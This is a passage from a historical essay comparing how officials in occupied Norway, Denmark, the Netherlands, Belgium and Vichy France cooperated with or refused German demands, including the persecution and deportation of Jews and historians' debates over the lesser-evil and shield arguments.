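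By then the government had given way. In the spring the ministry declared that the union was not political, and by mid-May it had abandoned the plan for a fascist teachers' organisation. The union continued to exist in name. *Articles about Sami school history* recounts that the union's leaders had appointed district heads in April and that it sent every teacher a magazine, which many posted back marked "Not subscriber". The Germans released the prisoners in stages, and the last were back in Oslo on 21 November. Quisling eventually gave up his plan for a corporative state.

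The government had arrested about 8 percent of the teachers. It needed the rest to reopen the schools, and NS had far too few qualified members to replace them. Arresting more teachers would have closed more classrooms.

### Established officials and party followers

The contrast between the two countries seems to suggest that occupiers do better ruling through established officials. Best got order and food through Danish ministers who had public support, while Quisling could not enrol the teachers. But the countries also differed in many ways other than who ran the ministries.

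Norway had fought for two months and was still at war. A Norwegian official who refused an order from Terboven could believe he was obeying his king, who spoke to the country from London, whereas a Danish official who refused to cooperate before August 1943 was disobeying his own king. Quisling's appointment was also partly a result of Norwegian resistance, since Terboven turned to NS only after his talks with the established politicians failed.

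Germany also wanted different things from the two countries. Norway's long coast mattered for the naval war, and Hitler feared an Allied landing there. He kept several hundred thousand soldiers in a country of about three million people, so Terboven had less need of popular ministers to keep control. In Denmark, Germany wanted farmers to keep producing, which soldiers could not easily enforce. Danish teachers might also have refused to train children for the Nazi party, but nobody ordered them to do it.

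Comparisons within each country are more useful because fewer things change at once. Norway's teachers were established officials who had taught under German occupation for almost two years. In February 1942 the demand on them changed, and they refused. NS ministers could still get officials who despised them to repair roads and collect taxes, because those officials would have done this work for any government.

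In the autumn of 1942 ordinary Norwegian policemen joined the new party-led State Police and NS paramilitaries in arresting Jews. POLIN Museum's *The Righteous in Norway* puts the number of Jews in the country before the war at about 2,200. The Germans deported more than 700 of them, and nearly all died. Denmark's elected government had refused to consider such a measure, whereas in Norway the NS government carried it out with the help of career officers.

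The police did not always obey either. In August 1943 the Germans executed Gunnar Eilifsen, an Oslo police officer who had refused to order the arrest of young women for avoiding labour service. They then threatened to shoot any senior police officer who disobeyed, according to the Auckland Star's *End of Tether* (1943).

That same month Danish ministers lost control of the strikes, although the parties supporting them had won almost 95 percent of the vote in March. The ministers' public standing had helped Germany while they asked Danes to tolerate an occupation that might last for years, but it helped much less once people expected Germany to lose. This fits Robinson's account of the two bargains, since even established officials could not give Best more cooperation than Danes would give them.

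By September 1944 the Germans feared that the Danish police would turn on them if the Allies landed, and complained that the police did nothing to stop sabotage. On 19 September German forces dissolved the police and sent much of the force to concentration camps. They replaced it with the Hipo corps, recruited largely from Danes who had served in Nazi units. Its men fought the resistance and provoked street brawls, but took no interest in ordinary police work. Crime rose steeply, and by winter shootings happened almost daily in some towns.

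## The Netherlands and Belgium: civil servants without a government

Germany invaded the Netherlands and Belgium on 10 May 1940, and within a week both governments had left their capitals. Queen Wilhelmina and the Dutch ministers went to London. The Belgian ministers went to France and later to London, but King Leopold III stayed and became a prisoner of war. The secretaries-general, the career civil servants who headed the ministries, were the highest national authorities still at work in either country. They had to deal with the Germans from the start, using rules their governments had left behind, whereas Danish civil servants took over only after elected ministers had dealt with the Germans for three years.

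### The instructions to stay

The Dutch cabinet had adopted its rules, the *Aanwijzingen* ("instructions"), in 1937. *Initial Choices and Conditions* describes a division of labour in which the queen and ministers would go abroad to make alliances and govern the colonies, while the civil service would stay and keep the administration working "in the interests of the population". An official should stay in his post as long as his work helped the population more than it helped the enemy, and he had to judge for himself when it no longer did.

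This is hard for an official to judge. If he allocates coal, he can count the houses he has heated, but he never sees the German soldiers his work frees for the front. He also has to guess what his successor would do, and the Germans, who know most about that, have a reason to frighten him. Above all, he applies the test to his whole job, while orders arrive one at a time. A single bad order rarely outweighs a winter of heated houses, so an official who repeats the test at every order can stay through all of them.

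Dutch officials should have found orders to act against Jews easier to judge. Bakker argues in *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering* that the measures they took broke the Aanwijzingen, the constitution and the Hague Regulations.

Belgium's parliament passed its law on the day of the invasion. Van den Wijngaert explains in *De politiek van het minste kwaad* that the law let officials use the powers of superiors who had left or could not be reached, and that parliament deliberately kept it vague. In June the secretaries-general asked lawyers, politicians and bankers how far these powers went. The advisers thought that each secretary-general could issue ministerial orders in his own field, but that they did not form a cabinet.

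Belgian officials also had a civil mobilisation booklet. *La Belgique docile* (Van Doorslaer, Debruyne and colleagues, 2007), a study for the Belgian Senate, reports that the booklet told nearly all of them to stay and to cooperate loyally with the occupier in the population's interest. An official who received an order that conflicted with his loyalty to the country should ask his superiors and follow their written reply. Most officials therefore did not have to judge for themselves, as the Dutch rules required, but the secretaries-general could not ask their superiors, the ministers, because none remained.

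The booklet was shaped by the German occupation of 1914–1918. *La convention de La Haye, la collaboration administrative en Belgique* (Van Goethem, 2006) traces the legal history of that occupation. In 1916 Belgium's highest court ruled that officials had to apply German decrees issued under Article 43 of the Hague Regulations, even where these contradicted Belgian law. That same year a senior Brussels prosecutor told the Germans that Belgian officials could not hand over compatriots wanted for political or military reasons, and the German governor accepted this. Early in 1918 the judges stopped work. The Germans replaced them with German courts, and the country fell into disorder. Belgian governments concluded that as much of the administration as possible should stay in Belgian hands.

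On 12 June 1940 the secretaries-general signed a protocol with the German military administration. They promised to carry out German decrees issued under the law of occupation as if they were Belgian laws, and the Germans promised them wide autonomy. In practice the secretaries-general could not issue a regulation without German approval.

The military administration was supervisory in Werner Best's sense. Gillingham (1974), in *The Baron de Launoit*, reports that it never had more than a thousand officials for Belgium and northern France, while the military government of the First World War had employed several times as many.

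A civilian, the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart, governed the occupied Netherlands. He left the system of government intact and replaced only a few senior officials with Nazi sympathisers, according to Joods Monument's *Civil administration*. The researcher Van Setten told a newspaper that each ministry had several dozen German supervisors, who had to initial everything. He thinks these supervisors valued the Dutch officials' expertise and helped them keep out incompetent members of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party (NL Times, 2023).

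### The Galopin doctrine

Before leaving Brussels, two Belgian ministers asked three leading financiers to guide the country through the occupation. The most powerful was Alexandre Galopin, governor of the Société Générale, a holding company with about 48 percent of Belgium's iron and steel production. A German report called him the uncrowned king of Belgium. His group advanced the money for civil servants' salaries until taxes came in again, so the secretaries-general depended on him at first.

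Under the Galopin doctrine, Belgian factories would work for Germany but would not make weapons or ammunition. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, the two official reasons were that Belgium needed something to exchange for imported food and that idle workers might be deported, as in 1916. Galopin admitted that crude steel could be as useful to an enemy as ammunition, but thought he had to draw the line somewhere.

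Gillingham rejects both reasons. Food imports dwindled to almost nothing, and Belgians lived on what they grew. The German officials who placed the orders had no authority over labour policy, and said so when Belgian negotiators asked them to spare workers in return for particular goods. Deliveries and deportations both rose until the end of 1943, but deportations should have fallen if production had protected workers. Deliveries grew by about 17 percent between 1941 and 1943, although Germany was becoming less able to coerce anyone.

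The parallel rise is not conclusive. Growing German demand drove both figures, and idle factories might have lost even more workers. Gillingham himself allowed that production might have protected labour in some other way. Van den Wijngaert also disagrees with him about food, arguing that Belgium still needed imported bread grain and that Germany controlled the imports.

Gillingham's one defence of industry was that if the factories helped spare Belgium a regime as harsh as the Dutch one, they did so by collaborating efficiently, not by resisting. Verhoeyen (1978), in *Enkele beschouwingen rond de houding van de Belgische industrielen*, calls this defence somewhat paradoxical.

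### From a form to a round-up in the Netherlands

Dutch officials took part in the persecution of Jews through a series of small administrative tasks. On 28 August 1940 the Germans orally told the Ministry of the Interior to stop appointing and promoting Jews. The secretaries-general discussed the order several times, protested and then agreed to carry it out, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Removal of Jews from Dutch Government and Public Bureaucracies*. A circular to the ministries followed on 30 September.

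In October every public employee received a declaration of descent to sign, with one form for "Aryans" and another for people with Jewish parents or grandparents. Almost everyone signed, including most of the Supreme Court, and the few who refused risked their jobs.

The Germans used the forms to identify whom to remove. In November they suspended about 2,500 Jewish public employees, at first on full pay and officially only temporarily. Lodewijk Visser, the president of the Supreme Court, was one of them. His colleagues did not protest publicly, whereas Norway's Supreme Court resigned over German decrees a few weeks later. At Leiden University the law professor Rudolph Cleveringa gave a speech against the dismissal of a Jewish colleague, and the students went on strike. The Germans imprisoned Cleveringa for about eight months and closed the university.

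In January 1941 a German decree ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register at the municipal population office or face up to five years in prison. Hardly any of the municipal clerks refused to handle the forms, and hardly anyone refused to register. About 160,000 people registered, of whom some 140,000 counted as fully Jewish under the German definition.

That spring the authorities began to issue a compulsory identity card with a photograph and fingerprint. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch head of the inspectorate of population registers, had designed it and was proud of how hard it was to forge. The Dutch government had rejected his plan for such a card shortly before the invasion. Officials later stamped a "J" on the cards of Jews. Anyone without a card risked arrest at a checkpoint.

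The secretaries-general had stayed in office partly to keep some influence, but they soon had very little over the treatment of Jews. When the Germans began moving Jews from Zaandam, Hilversum and Arnhem to Amsterdam, the secretary-general of the Interior, Karel Frederiks, asked the SS and police leader Hanns Rauter what would happen to them. According to Frederiks's draft letter about the meeting, which is in the teaching collection of EHRI, a European network for Holocaust research, Rauter told him politely that Jews did not count as Dutch, that the Germans would no longer discuss them with Dutch authorities, and that he should not interfere. Frederiks remained in office until September 1944.

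German police carried out the first large round-up, in Amsterdam in February 1941, and workers there responded with a strike. Regular deportations began in July 1942, with written summonses to "work" in Germany. Too few people obeyed, so from September Amsterdam policemen fetched Jews from their homes in the evenings. Their chief, Sybren Tulp, belonged to the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party, but most of his men did not. Some officers warned families or called in sick. In March 1943 a group of military policemen at Grootegast refused to arrest Jews, and the Germans sent them to the concentration camp at Vught.

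Refusal thus became more dangerous and less effective over time. An official who would not sign the form in October 1940 risked his post, while a policeman who refused by 1943 risked a camp. A mass refusal in 1940 would have left the Germans without a list of Jewish colleagues, but by 1943 they already had the addresses. Yet in 1940 the form seemed like mere paperwork, and few people thought it worth losing a job over.

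### Refusal and compliance in Belgium

In the autumn of 1940 the military administration asked the Belgian secretaries-general to issue decrees that defined who was a Jew, required Jews to register and excluded them from public office. They refused, citing the constitution. The Germans issued the decrees themselves on 28 October and relied on Belgian officials to carry them out. Despite their earlier refusal, the secretaries-general then sent the municipalities a circular about setting up the registers, according to the Buysse Commission, which investigated Belgian Jews' lost property. Van Goethem finds that all the municipalities concerned enforced the measures very actively.

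An uncooperative secretary-general could lose his post. In August 1940 the Germans had dismissed Jean-Charles Snoy et d'Oppuers from Economic Affairs, as Oorlogsbronnen's *Ministère des Affaires économiques. Direction de l'organisation professionnelle* notes, and appointed Victor Leemans. Leemans was close to the VNV, a Flemish nationalist party that collaborated with Germany. (He later moved towards the Belgian establishment, to the VNV's frustration.)

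Belgian cities diverged once the persecution became visible in the streets. From June 1942, Jews had to wear a yellow star. The mayors of greater Brussels refused to distribute the stars, so the Germans had to do it themselves, but Antwerp's municipal offices handed them out.

On 15 August 1942 Antwerp policemen helped the Germans seize about 1,000 Jews, including children and old people. A second raid on 27 August failed because some policemen had taken money to warn Jews. The Germans then ordered the Antwerp police to arrest 1,000 Jews the next day or go to prison, and the police delivered about 1,150. On 11 and 12 September policemen took part in another raid without being threatened, and 1,422 people were caught.

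Belgian police had the right to refuse to take part in arrests. Alexander von Falkenhausen, the head of the military administration, had explicitly recognised this in a letter of 24 July 1941. Van Goethem adds that the Germans were generally inclined to accept a refusal if the official could cite the Hague Regulations or a Belgian law.

Historians disagree about why Antwerp did not use this right. Lieven Saerens found stronger antisemitism in Antwerp than in Brussels, and a Catholic press there that attacked Belgian Jews as well as foreign ones. Van Goethem accepts this but thinks it is not a sufficient explanation, because until 1942 Antwerp's officials had behaved much like those of Brussels, Liège and Charleroi. He puts more weight on an administration's wish to keep its institutions going after a change of power. The same dispute arose over the report by Van Doorslaer and colleagues,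 when most of their advisory committee felt that its draft conclusion neglected circumstances, particularly in explaining Brussels and Antwerp.

### Why the death rates differed

The table gives the Anne Frank House figures for three countries. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* gives nearly the same percentages. The numbers in the Danish row are from the escape of October 1943.

| Country | Jews at the start of the occupation | Deaths | Share who died |
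|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | about 104,000 | about 74% |
| Belgium | about 66,000 | more than 25,000 | about 38% |
| France | about 320,000 | about 80,000 | about 25% |
| Denmark | about 7,500 | 52 | under 1% |

The Germans deported between 6 and 7 percent of Denmark's Jews. In the other three countries few of the people they deported came back.

Denmark is the least useful comparison. Danish Jews were helped to escape by a leak of the planned raid's date and by the closeness of neutral Sweden across the water, and Dutch officials could not have created either condition by resigning.

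One explanation for the gap between the Netherlands and Belgium is the type of German rule. Seyss-Inquart's civilian regime in the Netherlands gave the SS and the Nazi party more freedom than they had in Belgium, where the army stayed in charge until July 1944. The Belgian secretaries-general thought that party men treated an occupied country more harshly than soldiers did. Another explanation is that recent immigrants, many of them refugees, made up more than 90 percent of the Jews in Belgium, while most Jews in the Netherlands were Dutch citizens. People who had already fled one state may have been slower to trust letters from another.

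Antwerp is a problem for both explanations. It had the same military government as Brussels, and only 8 percent of its Jews were Belgian citizens. Yet at least 65 percent of the Jews registered in Antwerp died, against 37 percent in Brussels, 35 percent in Liège and 38 percent in Charleroi. All four cities had registered their Jews, so registration alone cannot explain why Antwerp's death rate was so much closer to the Dutch one.

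Antwerp differed from the other cities in more than the role of its police. The Germans organised four round-ups in Antwerp and only one in each of the other cities, and the August raids in Antwerp came as a surprise. Jews in Antwerp also lived closer together and had less help. One Catholic priest in eight helped Jews escape, compared with one in two in Brussels. The three raids in which Antwerp policemen took part caught about 3,570 people, equal to roughly a seventh of all the Jews from Belgium who died. Some of those caught would have been caught without the police.

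The French case suggests that cooperation alone does not explain survival rates, because French police carried out many of the arrests, yet three quarters of the country's Jews survived. Survival also varied within the Netherlands. Marnix Croes argues in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* that national percentages hide systematic differences between individuals, towns and regions, and lead historians to overrate some causes and underrate others.

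Administrative cooperation gave the Germans addresses and men to round people up. Without it, they would have needed far more of their own police in the Netherlands, and the deportations would probably have gone more slowly. It was therefore a major cause of the Dutch death toll. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the 36-point gap with Belgium it explains, since Belgian municipalities also kept registers and the two countries differed in other ways.

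### Testing the lesser-evil argument

The strongest version of the lesser-evil argument is that officials who stayed did help the Germans, but leaving would have hurt the population more. On this view, Germany would have taken steel and labour in any case, and an experienced official could delay, bargain and water down orders, which a party man in the same post would not do. Somebody also had to run the rationing in a country that could not easily feed itself.

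Van den Wijngaert largely accepts this for Belgium. Rations did not prevent hunger, but he thinks the food supply was far better than anyone could have expected. The secretaries-general slowed forced labour, which began a year later than in the Netherlands. He concludes that the policy greatly limited the damage of the occupation but also let Germany control the administration and economy with few men. In the Netherlands, Frederiks obtained protection for several hundred selected Jews. The Germans eventually deported them to Theresienstadt rather than to a death camp, and most survived.

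The decision of Belgian officials to stay in office cannot by itself explain why forced labour was delayed in Belgium, because the Dutch secretaries-general stayed too and the Netherlands did worse. The difference may have come from the German military administration in Belgium, which wanted a quiet population and working factories.

The argument also depends on what would have happened if the officials had left. The Germans repeatedly threatened to replace the Belgian committee with convinced collaborators. Van den Wijngaert thinks they never meant it, because lower officials obeyed only as long as their orders rested on Belgian law. The committee's members threatened more and more often to resign together but never did. After each major concession they considered resigning, decided to stay and moved the limit they had set earlier. Meanwhile the Germans brought in collaborators one post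 at a time. From April 1941 Gérard Romsée of the VNV ran the Ministry of the Interior, which supervised the municipalities.

The secretaries-general had more bargaining power than they used, and the argument for staying rested on the assumption that they were weak. A collective resignation might still have failed, and it might have brought in a civilian regime like the one in the Netherlands, as the committee feared.

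A more basic objection is that the lesser evil may not be lesser for everyone. The Aanwijzingen and the Belgian booklet both referred to the interest of the population as a whole. Bread benefits nearly everyone, and a competent official distributes it better. A register of Jews endangered the people listed in it, more so if a competent official kept it, and did not benefit the rest of the population. The good done with the bread can justify keeping the register only if refusing to keep it would have meant losing the bread.

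In Belgium, officials could sometimes refuse to carry out anti-Jewish measures and keep their posts. The secretaries-general refused to issue the anti-Jewish decrees and remained in office, and the Brussels mayors refused to distribute the yellow stars. There is less evidence for the Netherlands, where so few officials refused in 1940 that nobody learned how the Germans would have reacted to many refusals. The SS and police under Hanns Rauter punished later refusals severely.

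Van Doorslaer and colleagues accept that in the summer of 1942 Belgian authorities did not know what "work in the East" meant for the Jews being deported. They did know that the Germans were persecuting Jews, and the police could see that they were arresting small children and the elderly for supposed labour service. Even so, some policemen seem to have seen the arrests as ordinary duty. After the liberation, several Antwerp officers who had taken part in the raids went to the military prosecutor to report colleagues for insulting and hitting Jews. According to Van Goethem, it evidently had not occurred to them that their own part in the raids was a problem.

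## Vichy France

Germany defeated France in six weeks in the spring of 1940. On 16 June Philippe Pétain became prime minister. He was 84 and a national hero for his command at Verdun in 1916. Towns whose regiments had served under him there later produced more collaborators. On 10 July parliament, meeting in Vichy, voted 569 to 80 to give him full powers. The Germans therefore dealt with a government that had a good claim to be lawful, was still on French soil and was willing to order its civil servants to help them. They had no such government to work with in the Netherlands or Belgium.

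### The armistice

France and Germany signed the armistice on 22 June 1940. Its terms, given in English in World War II Database's *Franco-German Armistice* (1940), let German troops occupy the north and the whole Atlantic coast. Pétain's government kept the south, with about 45 percent of the territory and a third of the workforce. It also kept the colonies, a disarmed navy and a small army for internal order.

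Article III of the armistice gave Germany "all rights of an occupying power" in the north and required the French government to carry out German regulations there through its own administration. The government had to tell every official in the occupied zone to obey the German commanders and work with them "in a correct manner". A French prefect, who ran a department (roughly a county) for the government, therefore had a current order from a minister he could still consult, whereas Dutch and Belgian officials had to interpret old instructions from ministers who had left. A prefect who refused the Germans also disobeyed his own government. Vichy's laws applied in the north unless the Germans objected, so French officials ran the daily administration in both zones.

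Article XVIII made France pay for the occupying army but named no sum. In August the Germans set it at 20 million Reichsmarks a day. They had also fixed an exchange rate that greatly overvalued the mark, so the bill came to 400 million francs a day, far more than the troops cost to keep. German agencies spent much of the surplus on French goods, so France was paying for its own exports.

Article XX of the armistice required captured French soldiers, about 1.5 million of them, to stay in German camps until a peace treaty was signed. French ministers accepted this partly because they expected Britain to give in within weeks, but Britain fought on and no treaty followed. More than 900,000 prisoners were still in Germany in 1944.

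The armistice is a clear example of a commitment problem. France disarmed at once and then depended on German goodwill for the size of the payments, the return of the prisoners and traffic between the zones. When the Germans wanted a concession, they closed the demarcation line to people, post and goods. Article XXIV let them cancel the agreement immediately if France broke it, but gave France no matching right.

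### What Germany saved

By the American rule of thumb for a country in revolt, holding France, with its roughly 40 million inhabitants, would have taken about 800,000 security personnel. In mid-1942 Germany had about 3,000 police in the occupied zone. France had roughly 100,000 police and gendarmes, nearly 30,000 of them in and around Paris. The Germans also had security battalions, mostly of older soldiers, and combat divisions that guarded the coast or rested between campaigns. These troops could have crushed a revolt, but not run the tax offices or traced a suspect through a Paris suburb.

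Germany's strategy was to keep France quiet with as few soldiers as possible, so that the rest could fight Britain and the Soviet Union, according to Bowles's (2005) review of Simon Kitson's *Vichy et la chasse aux espions nazis*. Germany needed a French state that was too weak to affect the war but strong enough to suppress dissent and protect the flow of goods. To check that it stayed that way, Germany more than doubled the number of its intelligence agents in southern France in the year after the armistice. They infiltrated the army, the police and even the unit that guarded Pétain.

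### What Vichy wanted

Pétain's ministers wanted to govern the whole country, including the part under German occupation. They hoped to move back to Paris, which Article III of the armistice allowed, but the Germans never let them. They also expected Germany to win the war and wanted a good place for France in the Europe that followed. In October 1940 Pétain met Hitler at Montoire and then told the French on the radio that he was entering "the path of collaboration".

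Their other aim was to remake France. The government called its programme the National Revolution and replaced the republic's motto with "Work, Family, Fatherland". It dissolved the trade union confederations, appointed mayors in the larger towns instead of letting councils elect them, and purged Freemasons from the civil service. In October 1940 it passed a statute that barred Jews from public office, teaching and much of the press. The next day a second law let prefects intern foreign Jews.

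Until the 1970s most French people believed that Vichy had done such things under German pressure. The American historian Robert Paxton overturned this view in *Vichy France: Old Guard and New Order* (1972), which relied heavily on captured German records because French archives were mostly closed. He found no German order behind the statute on Jews. A draft of the statute that came to light in 2010 has handwritten changes, apparently by Pétain, that made it harsher.

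Paxton also found that Vichy pursued collaboration more eagerly than Germany did. In May 1941 Admiral François Darlan, then head of the government, offered German forces the use of bases in Syria, Tunisia and West Africa in exchange for political concessions. Germany cut the occupation payments by a quarter and released some older prisoners, but Hitler wanted a quiet and productive France rather than a partner, and most of the larger bargain was never carried out.

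Vichy sometimes did the Germans' work to keep them from doing it themselves. After a communist shot a German naval cadet in the Paris metro in August 1941, the government set up special courts that could sentence communists to death for acts committed before the law existed. Within a week the first court had sent three men to the guillotine. Ministers hoped this would keep the Germans from shooting hostages, but in October, after two more attacks, the Germans shot nearly 100.

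### Vichy's arrests of German spies

The Vichy government arrested about 2,000 people for spying for Germany between 1940 and 1942. Kitson discovered this in French files that the Germans had seized in 1943 and the Soviet Union had then kept in Moscow. At least 80 percent of those arrested were French citizens, and most often they had spied for money, food or travel passes. Part of the army's counter-espionage service operated behind a fake rural engineering company in Marseille because the armistice forbade such work.

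French officers had to release German citizens once the German authorities had identified them, but they could delay a release for more than a year by moving the prisoner around. They tortured some suspects. Military courts tried only French and Italian nationals, and the number they executed is uncertain because Bowles gives both about 40 and about 20. The service's head later claimed about 50 secret killings as well.

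Kitson argues that the service did this to keep every foreign power out of French affairs. He disagrees with former officers who called it resistance. The officers disliked Germany and sometimes sent reports on its forces to London, but they first removed anything sensitive about Vichy. In 1941 they also arrested 177 agents working for Britain or for Charles de Gaulle, the general who had left for London to continue the war. By protecting the state's autonomy, the officers helped to protect its policy of collaboration, which depended on having a state to bargain with. Kitson found no "double game" in which Pétain secretly worked for the Allies, although the Germans suspected one.

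Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, argue that nationalism, which is usually expected to produce resistance, can also produce collaboration, because political leaders attach it to other goals. France in 1940 was intensely nationalist and could have continued the war from its colonies, but most of its elites supported collaboration and most of the population went along. The French right expected Germany to win and saw a chance to suppress the left, which had governed France as recently as 1936–38. The right's persecution of the left then drove some of its opponents into resistance.

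Kocher and colleagues are right that nationalism alone cannot explain why a given person collaborated or resisted, since collaborators and resisters were both nationalists. But nationalism may still have affected how each side behaved. The officers Kitson describes would probably not have hunted German spies if they had cared only about defeating the French left.

### The police agreements and the Vel d'Hiv round-up

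Pierre Laval, whom Pétain had dismissed in December 1940, returned as head of the government in April 1942. He put the police under René Bousquet, a 32-year-old prefect. A few weeks later Carl Oberg arrived in Paris to command the SS and German police in France. Oberg wanted arrests that his 3,000 men could not make, while Bousquet wanted the French police to be a single force across both zones and to take no orders from Germans.

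At a meeting with SS officers on 2 July, Bousquet first said that French police would not arrest Jews in the occupied zone. The Germans warned him that Hitler would not understand such a position. Bousquet then agreed that French police would arrest foreign and stateless Jews in both zones, in the numbers the Germans wanted, if the Germans left French Jews alone for the time being. Pétain and Laval approved. According to a telegram from Theodor Dannecker, the SS officer responsible for deportations from France, Laval also proposed including children under 16 from the unoccupied zone. The Germans had not asked for them, and Dannecker waited about two weeks for Berlin's decision.

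On 16 and 17 July about 4,500 French policemen went door to door in Paris with cards that the police prefecture had compiled after a 1940 census of Jews. The cards listed some 27,000 people, and the police arrested about 13,000, including more than 4,000 children. They held the families for several days in the Vélodrome d'Hiver, an indoor cycling track with little water and hardly any working toilets. In camps south of Paris, gendarmes then separated the younger children from their parents. The Germans deported the parents to Auschwitz and then the children, almost none of whom survived. Most of the children were French by birth or by declaration, but the promise to spare French Jews had not protected them.

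Around half of the people listed on the cards escaped arrest, many because a policeman or a neighbour had warned them. Still, the French police made several times as many arrests in two days as the entire German police force in the occupied zone had enough men to make. In August they also made arrests in the south, where there were no German troops to force them. By the end of the year Vichy had handed over about 10,000 Jews from the unoccupied zone.

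On 8 August Oberg announced the concessions Bousquet had bargained for. The French police would be independent, would no longer have to name hostages and could bring most French suspects before French courts. In return they would fight communists, saboteurs and other enemies of the Reich. Three days later the Germans shot 88 hostages outside Paris. Oberg renewed the agreement in April 1943 and extended it to the south, but the Germans continued to take prisoners from French custody whenever they thought it necessary.

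The arrests also provoked political opposition. In late August several Catholic bishops had protests read aloud in their churches. Laval told Oberg in early September that the Church's opposition made it hard to deliver more Jews and asked him not to make new demands. By the end of the month, German police leaders in Paris had advised against mass arrests of French Jews because Pétain and Laval would oppose them, and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had agreed to wait. Oberg still needed the French police for other work. Like the Belgian secretaries-general, Laval could evidently refuse some demands without losing office.

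### How Vichy lost its authority

In 1942 Fritz Sauckel, who recruited foreign labour for the German war economy, demanded 250,000 French workers. Laval offered an exchange in which Germany would release one prisoner of war for every three skilled workers who volunteered. Too few workers volunteered. In September the government gave itself the power to conscript workers, and in February 1943 it created the *Service du travail obligatoire* (STO), a compulsory labour service that called up all men born between 1920 and 1922.

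Conscription worked well at first. Until the spring of 1943, Sauckel got nearly all of the roughly 500,000 workers he demanded, mainly because French officials drew up the lists and French police enforced them. But the STO affected families that earlier measures had not. In History Revealed's *Vichy France*, the historian Shannon Fogg says some people turned against the regime at this point, and others earlier, when the mass arrests of Jews began. Many young men hid on farms, and a minority joined the *maquis*, armed groups in the hills and forests. Policemen began to warn men before coming for them. In 1944 Sauckel asked France for several hundred thousand more workers and got only a few tens of thousands.

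By then Vichy had also lost nearly all of the colonies, fleet and unoccupied territory that it had hoped to trade for better terms. In the three weeks after the Allies landed in French North Africa in November 1942, German and Italian troops occupied the southern zone, the Germans disbanded the small armistice army, and French crews sank their fleet at Toulon to keep it out of German hands. Vichy could still offer its administration and police, but their usefulness depended on how far the French obeyed them.

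Laval founded the *Milice*, a paramilitary force, in January 1943. Its commander was Joseph Darnand, a decorated soldier on the extreme right. It claimed about 30,000 members, although far fewer served full time. Bousquet saw it as a competitor and refused to arm it, so Darnand turned to the SS, took an SS officer's rank in August 1943 and got weapons. At the end of 1943 the Germans forced Bousquet out, and Darnand took control of all the police and security forces. His courts-martial could sentence resisters to death without defence lawyers or a right of appeal. The Milice hunted Jews and resisters, tortured prisoners and murdered well-known politicians of the republic.

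Members of the Milice had local knowledge that German policemen lacked, and resisters often feared them more. But they made ordinary people less willing to help the authorities, and most communities regarded them as traitors. Like Quisling's party and the Danish Hipo corps, the Milice had a bargain with the occupier but hardly any with the population. In four years, France had moved from state collaboration run by career officials to collaborationists with police powers.

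The deportations show how useful the French police had been to Germany. Deportation trains took about 42,000 Jews from France in 1942 and about 17,000 in 1943. In August 1943 Laval refused to sign a decree that would have stripped many recently naturalised Jews of French citizenship so that the police could arrest them. The next month an SS unit under Alois Brunner came to Nice, where more than 20,000 Jews were living after the Italians withdrew. The unit had little help from the French police and no list of addresses. In about three months of raids on hotels, stations and flats, it caught fewer than 2,000 people.

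The numbers were also lower because by 1943 more Jews were in hiding, more people were willing to shelter them, and news of the deportations had spread. But these changes also made French cooperation less useful to the Germans, because police can find people most easily while they still live at their registered addresses and their neighbours still answer questions.

Vichy kept paying Germany almost until the end, even after Germany occupied the south and raised the daily payment to 500 million francs. The government's unpopularity did little to stop the payments, because the Bank of France could create the money without needing conscripts to report or policemen to make arrests. In August 1944 the Paris police, who had served the regime, went on strike and then seized their own headquarters. The Germans took Pétain to Germany, where his government no longer governed anyone.

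### The claim that Pétain was a shield

At his trial in 1945 Pétain said that he had protected the French while de Gaulle fought for them from abroad. According to Keene State College, France remembered the two men for about 25 years as a shield and a sword, a version of history the college calls reductionist. Robert Aron's *Histoire de Vichy* (1954) gave it scholarly support. The claim that Pétain shielded the French is the lesser-evil argument applied to a whole government. Its supporters point out that France never had a German civilian ruler like Seyss-Inquart, that two fifths of the country had no occupying troops for more than two years, and that three quarters of the Jews in France survived.

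Paxton answered by comparing France with countries that had no such government. If Vichy had shielded the French, they should have come out of the war better off than people in those countries. He found little sign of this. French rations were among the lowest in western Europe, and France sent Germany more workers than any other western country did and made enormous payments. France was larger and richer than its neighbours, which partly explains the totals for workers and payments. The low rations are harder to explain, because France had been one of the best-fed countries in Europe.

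The survival of French Jews remains the most disputed part of the claim. Roughly nine in ten Jews with French citizenship survived, compared with about six in ten foreign Jews. The historian Alain Michel argued in *Vichy et la Shoah* (2012) that this gap resulted from Vichy's policy of handing over foreigners to protect citizens. The politician Éric Zemmour later made the argument famous.

Most specialists reject the claim that Vichy protected French Jews. The historian Laurent Joly argues that Vichy's leaders weren't trying to save French Jews, whom they had already impoverished, registered and expelled from public life. They objected to deporting citizens mainly because it would damage the government's standing. French Jews also had more money than foreign Jews, spoke better French and knew more people who could hide them. Jacques Semelin, another French historian, attributes the high survival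 rate mainly to such resources, help from the population and the size of the country. The delay that Laval obtained in September 1942 probably did save lives, whatever his reasons. But it came after public protests had made the arrests politically difficult, and too late for tens of thousands of people whom French police had already arrested.

Historians have largely abandoned the shield thesis, and so has the French state. In 1995 President Jacques Chirac acknowledged that France had helped the occupier carry out the Vel d'Hiv round-up. It remains uncertain what Germany would have done without Vichy. It might have imposed a harsher regime, as it did in the Netherlands, but it would have had to find many more men to do so.

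### Did French rule reduce resistance?

The division of France seems to offer a way to measure what Germany gained from leaving a French government in place. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) compared municipalities on the two sides of the demarcation line and concluded that French rule significantly lowered resistance. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just on either side of a boundary and assumes that the boundary was drawn without regard to differences between them. If so, neighbouring villages should have been alike before 1940, and any later difference should come from who governed them.

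They studied the departments of Charente, Cher, Saône-et-Loire and Vienne, which the line divided, and counted acts of sabotage and armed attacks in each municipality. They left out municipalities that the line itself crossed, because the records did not show which side an attack had happened on. In their data, municipalities within 5 kilometres of the line averaged about 1.5 acts of sabotage on the German side and under 0.5 on the Vichy side.

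They attributed this to co-optation, meaning that Vichy gave some groups a share in power and so a reason not to fight. Right-wing groups, which had gained authority under Vichy, resisted less, and there was more violence where the excluded groups were strong.

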